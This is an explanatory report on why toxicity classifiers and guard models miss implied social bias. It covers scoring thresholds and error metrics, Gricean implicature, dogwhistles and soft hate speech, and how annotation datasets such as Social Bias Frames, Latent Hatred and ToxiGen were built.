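# Implied social bias in toxicity moderation: why classifiers miss it, and what explanations add

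## How toxicity classifiers work and what they are asked to detect

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores or labels text for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or hateful content. Newspapers use these classifiers to moderate comments, social networks use them to screen posts, and AI companies use them to check chatbot inputs and outputs. They do so mainly because of the volume of text. Human moderation is also expensive and exposes moderators to a steady stream of distressing material.

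A reader can spot much toxic text by its vocabulary, but some statements contain no slur, threat or insult and still put down a social group through what they imply. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." According to the paper, most listeners will take the speaker to mean that women, or at least the women who apply, are less qualified. They infer this from the wording and from shared expectations about why anyone would bring up standards. An implied social bias is a prejudiced claim about a social group that a statement conveys without stating it.

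Two other posts from the same paper contain swear words, unlike the hiring sentence. "You annoyed me every day for months you're a fucking moron" is open abuse of one person. "Kendrick just dropped the coldest video of all fucking time" is praise for a music video. A filter that looked only for swear words would correctly flag the first post, wrongly flag the second, and let through the hiring sentence, which is worded in professional language.

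### From post to decision

Suppose someone posts the hiring sentence under a newspaper article. The newspaper's software sends the text to a classifier, often without the comments above it or any information about who wrote it. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, or a separate score for each category, such as insult or threat. The software flags the text if its score is above a set threshold. If the post scored 0.35, for example, the software would flag it at a threshold of 0.2 but let it appear normally at a threshold of 0.7.

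The newspaper decides what happens to a flagged post. It can delete the post, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) also lists temporary holds, age barriers, warning labels and leaving the post out of recommendations. The paper also describes different ways of involving people. A moderator can decide each case with the score as a guide, or review only the posts that score close to the threshold. An operator with little money may let the software act alone, though Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used scoring service Perspective API, advises against this.

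Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to the comment software Talk, describes an early set-up for news sites with a default toxicity threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software hides it and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. The moderator can therefore accept a harmless comment that scored 0.9, but will not review a harmful one that scored 0.35 unless somebody reports it.

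A Perspective score of 0.35 does not mean that a text is mildly toxic or has a 35 per cent chance of being toxic. As Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), the scores do not track how severe a text is, how common such texts are or how many annotators would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real comment section. Researchers then turned them into yes-or-no labels at cut-offs such as 0.7, often without justifying or even reporting the choice. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes the scores from its own moderation service as signals for an application's policy and advises against using them to block content automatically. It also warns that custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

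### Four kinds of classifier

Toxicity classifiers use quite different kinds of models. The older design is the **encoder classifier**, a smaller language model such as BERT that turns a text into a list of numbers and then into a score for each label. Developers take a model already trained on ordinary text and fine-tune it on thousands of comments that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. Detoxify, a freely available classifier, is a version of BERT fine-tuned on comments released by Jigsaw. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) reports Detoxify scores of 0.10 for "Time to boycott Amazon" and 0.51 for "Catch them and throw them all in prison".

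Such a classifier has to infer the policy from similarities among the examples that people marked unsafe, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, because it isn't given written rules. If the annotators saw nothing wrong with sentences like the one about hiring women, training pushes the model towards low scores for them. Changing the policy requires new labels and retraining, but encoders are small and fast. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for checking chatbot conversations that has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 7 to 27 billion for the larger systems it competes with. The model also takes the names of its tasks and labels as part of its input, so the distinction between this design and the newer ones is becoming less clear.

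A **commercial scoring service** is a model that a company runs on its own machines. Customers send text over the internet and get scores back, often without knowing what sort of model produced them. Perspective API has been the best known since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. OpenAI's service, like Perspective, is free. It returns an overall flag plus a verdict and a score for each category. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training data combine de-identified real-world text, expert labels and synthetic examples, and active learning picks out the texts most worth labelling next. Customers can choose their own thresholds but cannot change what the model learned to treat as hateful.

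An operator can use a **general language model given a policy** without special training. The operator prompts a model of the kind behind chatbots with the platform's rules and the post, and asks for a verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides such rules into labels (what to look for), a rationale (why it matters) and details (how to apply the labels, including the exceptions). The full text runs to about 3,000 words for the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 for Meta, the owner of Facebook. The operator can instead supply past decisions for the model to generalise from. Either way, a new policy takes effect as soon as someone edits the prompt, and the model can give a reason with its verdict.

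A **guard model** is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe under a set policy. Meta released an early one, *Llama Guard*, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) collected roughly 14,000 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply, had experts label them, and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of the pairs. Each prompt included a list of forbidden categories. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds codes for the categories violated. The probability it gives to that first word can serve as a score.

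Later guard models differ in how they take in policies and what they return. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several. Llama Guard 3 works from 14 hazard categories. ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a written policy and gives the probability that a text violates it, which Chance and Chang threshold at 0.5. WildGuard gives yes-or-no verdicts without naming a category. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model that takes a plain-language question about a safety concern and returns a single score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the developer and reasons through it in writing before giving its conclusion. This takes time and computing power, so inside OpenAI small, fast classifiers first select which texts get the slower review. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model reasoning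 from the policy alone.

### Counting the errors

All of these systems mistakenly pass some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones. To illustrate the standard measures with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts as follows.

| Score | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | 30 | 2 |
| 0.20 to 0.69 | 60 | 13 |
| Below 0.20 | 10 | 85 |

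With the threshold at 0.70, the classifier flags 32 posts.

- The **miss rate**, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful posts that get through: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The **false-alarm rate**, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags: 2 of 100, or 2%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful posts that it catches, here 30%. Recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%.
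- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful: 30 of 32, or 94%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the low recall drags it down.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, is 64%. A classifier with the opposite fault, which missed 2 harmful posts and flagged 70 harmless ones, would have the same accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) argues for reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because neither accuracy nor F1 shows which mistake a model tends to make.

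With the threshold lowered to 0.20, the same classifier flags 90 harmful posts and 15 harmless ones. The miss rate falls from 70% to 10%, the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 15%, and F1 nearly doubles to 0.88. The classifier had already scored most harmful posts above most harmless ones, but the first threshold was higher than most of the harmful posts' scores.

The usual measure of ranking is the **area under the ROC curve**, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered from the top of the scale to the bottom. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Of the 10,000 possible pairs in the table, the harmful post falls in a higher band in 8,040 and the two share a band in 1,690. Counting each shared band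 as half gives an AUC of about 0.89. This figure is the same at both thresholds, so a classifier with a respectable AUC can still miss 70% of harmful posts at the threshold actually in use.

A threshold of 0.70 can still make sense because far less than half of real traffic is harmful. If 200 of 10,000 posts are harmful and the same rates apply, a threshold of 0.20 catches 180 of them but also flags 1,470 harmless posts, so only about one flag in nine is right. A threshold of 0.70 catches 60 and wrongly flags 196. An operator with three moderators may well prefer 0.70, even though it lets 140 harmful posts through.

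Lowering the threshold helps only with harmful posts that score above most harmless ones. The hiring sentence, with its invented score of 0.35, is in the middle band, so a threshold of 0.20 would catch it. If it had scored 0.05, it would be among the 85 harmless posts at the bottom, and catching it would also mean flagging much ordinary conversation. That would be a failure of the model, and fixing it would require a better model or more information about the text.

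### What counts as toxic

All these measures assume that someone has already sorted the posts into harmful and harmless, and people disagree about how to do that. **Toxicity** is the broadest label. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* applies it to comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make people leave the conversation. The hiring sentence is polite, so whether it meets this definition largely depends on whether "disrespectful" covers an implied claim. But according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the annotators who labelled Perspective's training data used a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the likelihood of driving people away was enough. An annotator could therefore have marked the sentence toxic just because a woman might read it and leave. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the link between toxicity and leaving,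 because the same comment can repel some readers and attract others.

**Hate speech** is narrower than toxicity. It attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Calling a colleague a moron is toxic but not hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that includes "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people on the basis of who they are, though the UN adds that international law has no universal definition. OpenAI's category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate", while Llama Guard 3 uses the words "demeans or dehumanizes". The hiring sentence arguably demeans women, but it is harder to argue that it promotes hatred of them.

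**Implicit hate speech** is hate speech that uses coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, instead of slurs or open attacks. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) sort it into six main types, including veiled threats, irony, and claims that the majority is the real victim of racism. Implied stereotypes are only one part of what they cover.

**Implied social bias** overlaps with implicit hate speech, but a speaker can convey it without any hostility. In one post from *Social Bias Frames*, the writer complains about being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists. The post is annotated as offensive but not intended to offend, with the implied claim that Korean people have weird names. Whether such a post is also hate speech depends on which of the many definitions is used. Of the 135 hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 71 borrow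 an earlier definition, 41 provide their own and 23 report none.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that one utterance can be legal, removable under a platform's rules, and toxic in one dataset but non-toxic in another, without anyone being inconsistent. A classifier's error rates likewise depend on how annotators labeled the test set. If a classifier passes the hiring sentence, that counts as correct when the annotators labeled the sentence harmless and as a miss when they labeled it harmful.

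## How a sentence conveys a bias it does not state

The speaker of the hiring sentence never said that women are less qualified, so a reader who objects to that claim must have inferred it. Philosophers of language have studied such inferences since the 1970s, mostly with harmless examples, and linguists now apply the same ideas to political speeches and news comments. Most of their evidence comes from close analysis of single sentences, which can explain how a sentence conveys a bias to a hearer but not how often this happens.

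### Grice's account

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People who talk to each other usually have some common purpose, he observed, and each expects the other to contribute to it. He called this the **cooperative principle** and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
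- **Quality:** do not say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers often break these maxims, and Grice wanted to know what hearers do when someone seems to break one on purpose. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the professor could have commented on the student's philosophy, and that a reference should do so. The most likely explanation is that the professor has nothing good to say about it. Grice called this an **implicature**, meaning something a speaker conveys beyond the literal content, which the hearer works out from the words, the context and shared expectations.

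Suppose a manager in a recruitment meeting says "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women," and nobody has mentioned standards until then. A hearer can reason as follows.

1. The manager has said that the company should not lower its standards as a way of hiring more women. The manager has said nothing about how qualified women are.
2. Taken literally, the remark is almost empty. Hardly anyone wants lower standards for their own sake, and nobody in the room has proposed them. The manager seems to be breaking the maxim of relation.
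3. The manager is presumably being cooperative, so the remark must have a point. It would have one if the manager believed that hiring more women would mean lowering the standards.
4. That belief makes sense if too few women can meet the present standards. The company could also find more women by advertising more widely, but the manager has passed over that possibility. Here the hearer has to supply a background belief, the stereotype that women are less able to do the work.
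5. The manager can expect people to reason this way and has done nothing to stop them. The manager has therefore implied that women, or at least the women who apply, are less qualified.

The hearer has to know that other people believe the stereotype in step 4, but doesn't have to believe it themselves. A hearer who had never come across it might stop at a milder conclusion, such as that few qualified women apply to this company.

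Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, discusses a political case in which far fewer people know the background belief. George W. Bush liked to declare his opposition to the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that no black person could be a citizen. Everyone opposes that decision and it was irrelevant to the question he was answering, so he must have meant something else. Anti-abortion campaigners often cite Dred Scott as an example of a bad ruling that needed overturning. Listeners who knew this could work out that Bush opposed abortion, while others were puzzled.

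### Presupposition, generics and dogwhistles

A speaker can also convey a bias by taking it for granted. "Not everyone realises that older workers struggle with new software" is about what people realise, but it **presupposes** that older workers do struggle. The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the main claim, or turn it into a question, and check what is still assumed. "Everyone realises that older workers struggle with new software" still assumes that they struggle, and so does the same sentence phrased as a question. A colleague who answers the original remark with "That's not true" will seem to be disputing how many people realise it. To defend older workers, the colleague has to interrupt the conversation and dispute something the speaker only assumed.

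Saul describes a similar idea from the philosopher Jason Stanley, who calls such material "not-at-issue content". It enters the **common ground** (the information people in a conversation treat as shared) without anyone openly proposing it. Hearers may therefore fail to notice it, and those who do notice will find it awkward to object.

Real sentences often combine ways of implying something that philosophers treat separately. The hiring sentence, for example, also relies partly on presupposition. If the manager had said "We *should* lower our standards to hire more women", the recommendation would be reversed, but the sentence would still suggest that hiring women goes with lower standards.

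**Generic statements** attribute a trait to a group without giving a number, as in "Boys don't like reading". The speaker states the link between group and trait, but not how many boys they mean or why those boys are like that. In *The original sin of cognition* (2017), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" and "sharks attack bathers" although very few mosquitoes or sharks do either. Earlier work suggests that people accept a generic when so few members of the group have the trait if the trait is dangerous or appalling. Leslie argues that some prejudiced beliefs form in the same way, and that a few violent acts by members of a group can be enough for people to accept a generic about the whole group.

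The central case in Wodak and Leslie (2017) is a father who makes a generic remark about black people to his children. They argue that he tells the children that black people are essentially different from white people, which goes well beyond reporting what some individuals have done. The milder remark about boys may likewise suggest that disliking books is part of being a boy. A teacher who names six boys in the class who love reading would refute "No boy in this class likes reading", but not the generic remark.

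Philosophers disagree about how much of the harm comes from the grammar. In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, Saul questions the popular idea that generics play a special role in perpetuating injustice. "Most boys don't like reading" isn't a generic, but a boy who likes books might find it just as discouraging as the generic "Boys don't like reading."

A **dogwhistle** is a coded term that only some hearers recognise, or one that influences hearers without their recognising it. Saul calls the first kind overt and the second covert. Bush's remark about Dred Scott was overt, since the intended listeners knew that he was sending them a message. So was his phrase "wonder-working power", which sounds like ordinary speech-writing to most people but means the power of Christ to fundamentalist Christians.

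"Inner city" is one of Saul's examples of a covert racial dogwhistle. In a 2005 experiment she describes, Hurwitz and Peffley asked Americans whether they would rather spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. For a random half, the question included the words "inner city" before "criminals". People's racial attitudes were related to their answers only when the question included those words. In that version, people who held negative stereotypes of black people and thought the justice system fair were more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views were more likely to reject them.

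Grice's account does not fit covert dogwhistles well. As Saul explains, a covert dogwhistle conveys no particular claim for a hearer to work out. It makes the hearer's existing attitudes influence a question they would not otherwise have affected, and it works only while the hearer is unaware of it. The professor's hint in a reference letter, by contrast, fails if the reader doesn't notice it.

### Deniability

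A speaker can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction, a property Grice called **cancellability** and used as a test. For example, the manager could say, "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women, and we won't have to, because we get plenty of excellent female applicants." Presuppositions are not always so easy to cancel: "Everyone realises that older workers struggle with new software, but they don't struggle" is a contradiction.

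Cancellability also protects a manager who did mean to insult women. If a colleague objects, the manager can reply "I only said that standards matter", which is consistent with the literal words. But the other people in the meeting have already drawn the inference, and some may go on believing it despite the denial.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp calls this **insinuation**. In Saul's summary of her account, the speaker wants the hearer to recognise the message but keeps it off the conversational record and is unwilling to admit to it. According to Monaco's *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, a speaker may do this to be polite, to avoid responsibility, or to gain an advantage over someone who is more a rival than a partner in the conversation. The manager might think the indirect wording is tactful.

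Exactly how insinuation works is unsettled. On one reading of Camp, the speaker keeps deniability because the message never enters the common ground. Schlombs (2021), in *Is Speaker-Meaning without Common Ground Uptake Possible?*, finds this puzzling, since the speaker must intend the audience to believe something but also intend it not to become shared information. Office life seems to offer many examples, where everyone in a meeting knows what the manager meant but nobody acts as if the manager had said it.

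Deniability has limits. *Sounds of Silence or Are We Responsible for What We Avoid Saying* (2017), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, warns that if even the remotest alternative reading were a good enough excuse, all responsibility for interpretation would pass from the speaker to the hearer. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, argues that indirect speech gives speakers significant but not complete protection. Hearers can hold a speaker to an off-record message if the only reasonable interpretations of the words commit the speaker to it. For example, a mobster who admires a shop and adds that it would be a shame if it burned down has made a threat, even if he later denies it.

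Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that plausible deniability also helps prejudice spread. Her examples are dogwhistles, generic stereotypes and racial figleaves (remarks such as "I'm not racist, but" that make what follows seem less racist). All three make a message look more acceptable, so people risk less by repeating it.

### Soft hate speech

Speakers can get the same protection for a whole argument. Take this comment under a local news story: "Every town has a right to feel safe. Since the asylum hostel opened, people on my street have started locking their doors." The first sentence expresses a value nearly everyone shares, and the second may be true. Together they invite the reader to conclude that asylum seekers are dangerous and that the town should get rid of them.

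Discourse researchers call this **soft hate speech**, a term from Assimakopoulos, Baider and Millar's *Online Hate Speech in the European Union* (2017), a study of news comments and young people's views across several European countries. In their usage, "hard" hate speech is prohibited by law, while "soft" hate speech is lawful but raises serious concerns about intolerance and discrimination. Whether a comment counts as hard or soft can therefore vary by country.

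Later work focuses on the reasoning. In *Studying soft hate speech online*, Serafis and Wildfeuer (2025) stress that soft hate speech gives people a rationale for hatred, whereas a slur only expresses it. They consider it even more dangerous than hard hate speech because it escapes the law and may gradually dull the public's reaction. Assimakopoulos and Serafis (2025) develop this argument-based view in *Why soft hate speech matters*, which Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) draw on in *SoftHateBench* to describe soft hate as hostility that sounds like common sense. The writer appeals to a shared value such as safety or tradition, connects it selectively to a claim about a group, and leaves the reader to infer that exclusion is justified. Su and colleagues formalize this as an argument model in which the value and the claim are stated and the hostile conclusion is implied.

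Researchers define soft hate speech differently. Serafis and Assimakopoulos (2024), in *Zooming in on the study of soft hate speech*, use the term for any implicit, covert or indirect hate speech that stays below the legal threshold. Su and colleagues classify irony and coded language as hard hate if they break a law or a platform's rules, and reserve "soft" for argument that sounds reasonable. The hostel comment is soft under both definitions, but a sarcastic joke about asylum seekers might not be.

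In IFILNOVA's *On soft hate speech*, the programme of a workshop in Lisbon, the linguist Dima Mohammed describes the case of a Portuguese politician who faced a hate speech charge but was not convicted. The charge concerned public messages that accused members of the Roma community of wrongdoing. Mohammed reconstructed the argument that connects the messages and concluded that its unstated part incites people to act against Roma, possibly with violence. She holds the politician responsible for the incitement as a matter of discourse, even if not in law. This judgment depends on her reconstruction being right.

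### Whose bias is it?

In all these accounts, the hearer has to infer much of what the speaker means, and can get it wrong. Suppose the hiring sentence comes from a female engineer whose boss has just offered to drop the coding test for women. She finds the offer insulting because she thinks women can pass the test. She uses the same words as the manager but holds the opposite opinion of women. A reader who sees only the sentence may still accuse her of believing that women are less qualified. Since the reader supplied the stereotype in step 4 of the derivation, the bias in this case seems to be the reader's.

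One reply appeals to **speaker intention**. On Grice's view, a speaker does not imply everything that a hearer infers. The engineer did not mean to convey that women are less qualified, so the accusation is mistaken. The manager did mean it and cannot shift the blame to the audience. A speaker can also intend to convey a claim without intending to offend. The writer who complained about Korean names in *Social Bias Frames* probably did mean that the names are weird, even though the annotators saw no intent to offend.

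This reply gives a clear answer in principle, but a moderator cannot observe what the speaker was thinking. Hearers also do not always recover a single, definite message. In a chapter of the 2017 book, Rebecca Vella Muskat and Stavros Assimakopoulos call an implicature stronger or weaker according to how confident the hearer can be that the speaker intended it. One Maltese commenter sarcastically thanked the "geniuses" who had signed an agreement that let other EU countries send asylum seekers back to Malta. The comment strongly conveys anger at the politicians and, more weakly, a dislike of migrants. The hiring sentence probably conveys opposition to a recruitment drive more strongly than it conveys a low opinion of women, which makes the low opinion easier to deny.

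Another reply is to judge a remark by what a reasonable hearer would conclude from the words in their context. This test of **reasonable uptake** follows Camp's standard and does not require knowing the speaker's private thoughts. If nobody has proposed lower standards, it is hard to explain the manager's remark without some assumption about women's ability. In the engineer's meeting, her boss's offer explains why she spoke, so the insulting reading is no longer the reasonable one.

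Vella Muskat and Assimakopoulos analyse another comment whose wording leaves few reasonable readings. The writer suggested that adults with "unwanted sexual urges" should be able to get help, and that it "shouldn't matter" whether the urges are "for men or young boys". The writer also objected to parents sending a gay child to conversion therapy. Even so, it is hard to find a reasonable reading of "men or young boys" that does not equate homosexuality with paedophilia.

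But reasonable people differ in what they know and have experienced, and annotation studies have measured how far they disagree. Camp's test is also demanding. If a speaker is accountable only when every reasonable reading includes the biased claim, many mild remarks will pass, including some meant as insults.

Another answer looks at **effects on the audience**, regardless of what the speaker meant or the hearer consciously understood. In the "inner city" experiment, those two words changed how people's racial attitudes related to their answers, whatever they thought the question meant. Saul uses the Willie Horton advertisement to show how such effects can spread through people who do not intend them. The advertisement, used in George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, told the story of a convict who committed rape and assault while on leave from prison. It showed a photograph of Horton,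 who was black, but never mentioned race. Among voters who resented black people's demands for equality, greater exposure to the advertisement was associated with greater support for Bush. Reporters repeatedly broadcast it in stories about crime or negative campaigning, most of them probably without a racial motive. Saul does not hold such people responsible for the original dogwhistle, although they brought it to a much larger audience.

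The link between racial resentment and support for Bush began to weaken after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. This fits Saul's view that a covert dogwhistle becomes less effective once people think consciously about race. It suggests that spelling out an implied bias may help counter it, but the evidence comes from one American election, and Saul has become less sure that voters will reject openly racist appeals.

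However, effects are a poor basis for deciding what to remove. Saul also reports a 2002 experiment in which Valentino and colleagues showed people versions of a political advertisement that criticised wasteful government spending. Racial resentment had more influence on which candidate people preferred even when the pictures were neutral, such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty. The relationship disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotype, for instance by showing black families during the words about hard-working Americans. A moderator cannot reasonably delete every complaint about government spending. Moreover, these experiments measured political preferences, not harm to the people the stereotypes describe.

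Reasonable uptake is therefore the most useful standard for moderation, because a moderator can apply it to a text and its context. The objection is partly right, since the hiring sentence alone does not establish what the speaker thinks of women. But the manager chose those words for a meeting where they had no other obvious point, so the listeners did not simply imagine the implication.

### The same words in another context

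The hiring sentence never states that women are less qualified. It uses the vocabulary of job adverts and company reports, so a classifier that relies on word patterns is unlikely to give it a higher toxicity score than those texts. Blocking the exact sentence would achieve very little because, as Grice noted, an implicature usually depends on what the speaker has said rather than on the exact wording. For example, "The bar stays where it is, even if that means fewer female engineers" conveys much the same idea in almost entirely different words.

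Dogwhistles depend far more on the exact phrase. A word list could catch "inner city", but also a charity's report on inner-city schools. Saul makes a similar point about "welfare", which Stanley believes now carries the message that black people are lazy. Saul imagines a black speaker telling a left-wing black audience that her mother was on welfare while studying for the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. That use is very unlikely to make anyone in the room think less of black people.

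Automatic detection is still possible. To follow the derivation, a system would need to know the stereotype and have some idea why people bring up standards when discussing hiring women. A language model could learn both from enough text. But it could not tell the engineer from the manager if the newspaper's software sent it only the sentence, without the comment she was answering.

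## What annotators see in the same statement

Annotators usually see the same sentence without context that a classifier does, so they can't tell the manager from the engineer either. Each has to guess who would say it and why, and their guesses differ. How much they differ depends on the question they're asked, the kind of text and the annotators themselves.

### The Social Bias Frames questionnaire

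In Social Bias Frames, an annotation scheme by Sap and colleagues, annotators record the inferences behind a post by answering up to seven questions about it. The table gives one plausible set of answers for "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The group and the implied statement come from the paper, and the other answers are illustrative.

| Variable | What the annotator decides | Possible answers | Hiring sentence |
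|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Could the post offend anyone? | yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Intent | Did the writer mean to offend? | yes, probably, probably not, no | probably not |
| Lewdness | Does it contain sexual references? | yes, maybe, no | no |
| Group reference | Does it target a group, or only an individual? | group, individual only | group |
| Targeted group | Which group? | free text, with suggestions | women |
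| Implied statement | What does it imply about them? | short free text | women are less qualified |
| In-group speech | Might the writer belong to the group? | yes, maybe, no | maybe |

The offensiveness question is broad because earlier work found that asking whether a post could offend "anyone" catches more harmful posts. Annotators who aren't offended can still answer yes if they think someone else would be. Intent is a separate question because of posts like the complaint about Korean names. The group question separates abuse of one person from remarks that draw on a whole group's standing in society. For each group, annotators write two to four stereotypes in a simple form such as "women are ...". The last question is included because reclaimed slurs and jokes at one's own expense sound different from a member of the group. The hiring sentence doesn't reveal the writer's gender, so the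 right answer is "maybe". An annotator who pictured the manager and chose "no" would be wrong about the engineer.

Annotators who see no possible offence skip all the questions about groups. Someone who reads the hiring sentence as a remark about standards therefore records no stereotype. The data do not show whether that person missed the implication or noticed it and thought it harmless.

Sap and colleagues applied the form to 44,671 posts, with three annotators for each. Nearly 14,000 posts came from three Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes, and another 12,000 from hate communities such as the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Most of the rest were tweets from older toxicity datasets. Only 2,011 posts, under 5%, came from a collection of possible microaggressions (everyday slights, often unintended), where the hiring sentence would probably fit best. ElSherief and colleagues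 later found that 31% of the corpus is questions that set up a mean joke. The agreement figures therefore mostly cover jokes and fairly open hostility.

Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, but some of that agreement is due to chance. They marked posts offensive about 45% of the time, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree on about half the posts (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). **Krippendorff's alpha** divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here that is (0.76 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or just over 0.51, which matches the published 0.51.

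Alpha was 0.62 for lewdness, which a reader can often recognise from the vocabulary, but only 0.48 for group reference and 0.46 for intent. Annotators chose exactly the same group 80% of the time (alpha 0.50). They agreed on in-group speech 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.17 because they answered yes so rarely that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. None of these figures covers the implied statements, which annotators wrote in their own words.

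The annotators were crowdworkers from the US and Canada, paid to do small tasks online. Of these, 55% were women, 82% were White, and 4% each were Black, Hispanic and Asian. If each person had labelled the same number of posts, chosen at random, about 88% of posts would have had no Black annotator, and the share would have been about the same for posts about Black people.

### Tweets from hate groups

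For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues looked for statements that were hateful but not openly so, in places where hateful intent was likely. They took eight types of US hate group from a list by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 from the three most-followed Twitter accounts of each type. They kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology, then used a classifier and lists of offensive words to remove the openly abusive ones.

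Three crowdworkers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. They worked from a definition and examples and had passed a short test. At least two of the three agreed on 95% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 46%. The majority labelled 933 tweets explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 not hate.

The next task was to sort the implicit tweets into six categories. The table gives the number of tweets in each category before and after the researchers added examples of the rarer kinds.

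| Category | Example from the paper | Found | After additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement to violence, including praise of hate groups | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Inferiority language | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 241 | 863 |
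| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 134 | 797 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A mock plea for black people in Chicago to stop killing one another | 1,032 | 1,133 |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 57 | 666 |

Crowdworkers could not do this reliably. In three trial batches of around 200 tweets, they agreed less than 30% of the time. The researchers then trained three research assistants on seven small batches, resolving disagreements after each one. On the next 150 tweets, the assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 (another chance-corrected measure, on a similar scale to alpha), and in a check halfway through the work it was 0.55. The crowdworkers' figure is raw agreement, so correcting it for chance would widen the gap.

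Some of the difficulty arises because the categories overlap. The hiring sentence could go under inferiority language or under stereotypes. The assistants had also practised agreeing with one another, so a kappa of about 0.6 shows that people can learn to apply this scheme fairly consistently, though another team might have settled the borderline cases differently. After the checks, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets. They rejected 15% of the tweets that the crowd had called implicit hate, leaving 4,153 of the 4,909.

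The additions brought the corpus to 6,346 implicit tweets. ElSherief and colleagues found some of the added tweets by running a classifier over unlabelled tweets and took others from existing datasets. One of those datasets was Social Bias Frames, so the two corpora are not fully independent. The assistants labelled the added tweets as well. For each tweet, two annotators then wrote down the target and the implied statement.

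Newer datasets show the same difficulty with implicit content. The annotators of *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) treats implicit hate and implicit stereotype as separate questions, because a message can express open hatred while only hinting at the trait it attributes to the group, or the reverse. An annotator using that scheme could record a stereotype in the hiring sentence without having to decide how hostile the speaker was.

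### Statements written by a machine

In collections of implied bias taken from the internet, posts that mention a minority are mostly hateful, so a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *ToxiGen* by having the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, with roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements for each.

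The researchers began with human-written sentences about each group, taking harmless ones from news articles and blogs and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 several examples at a time, and it generated a similar sentence. They added the best results to the examples and repeated the process. They labeled each generated statement toxic or harmless to match the examples in its prompt.

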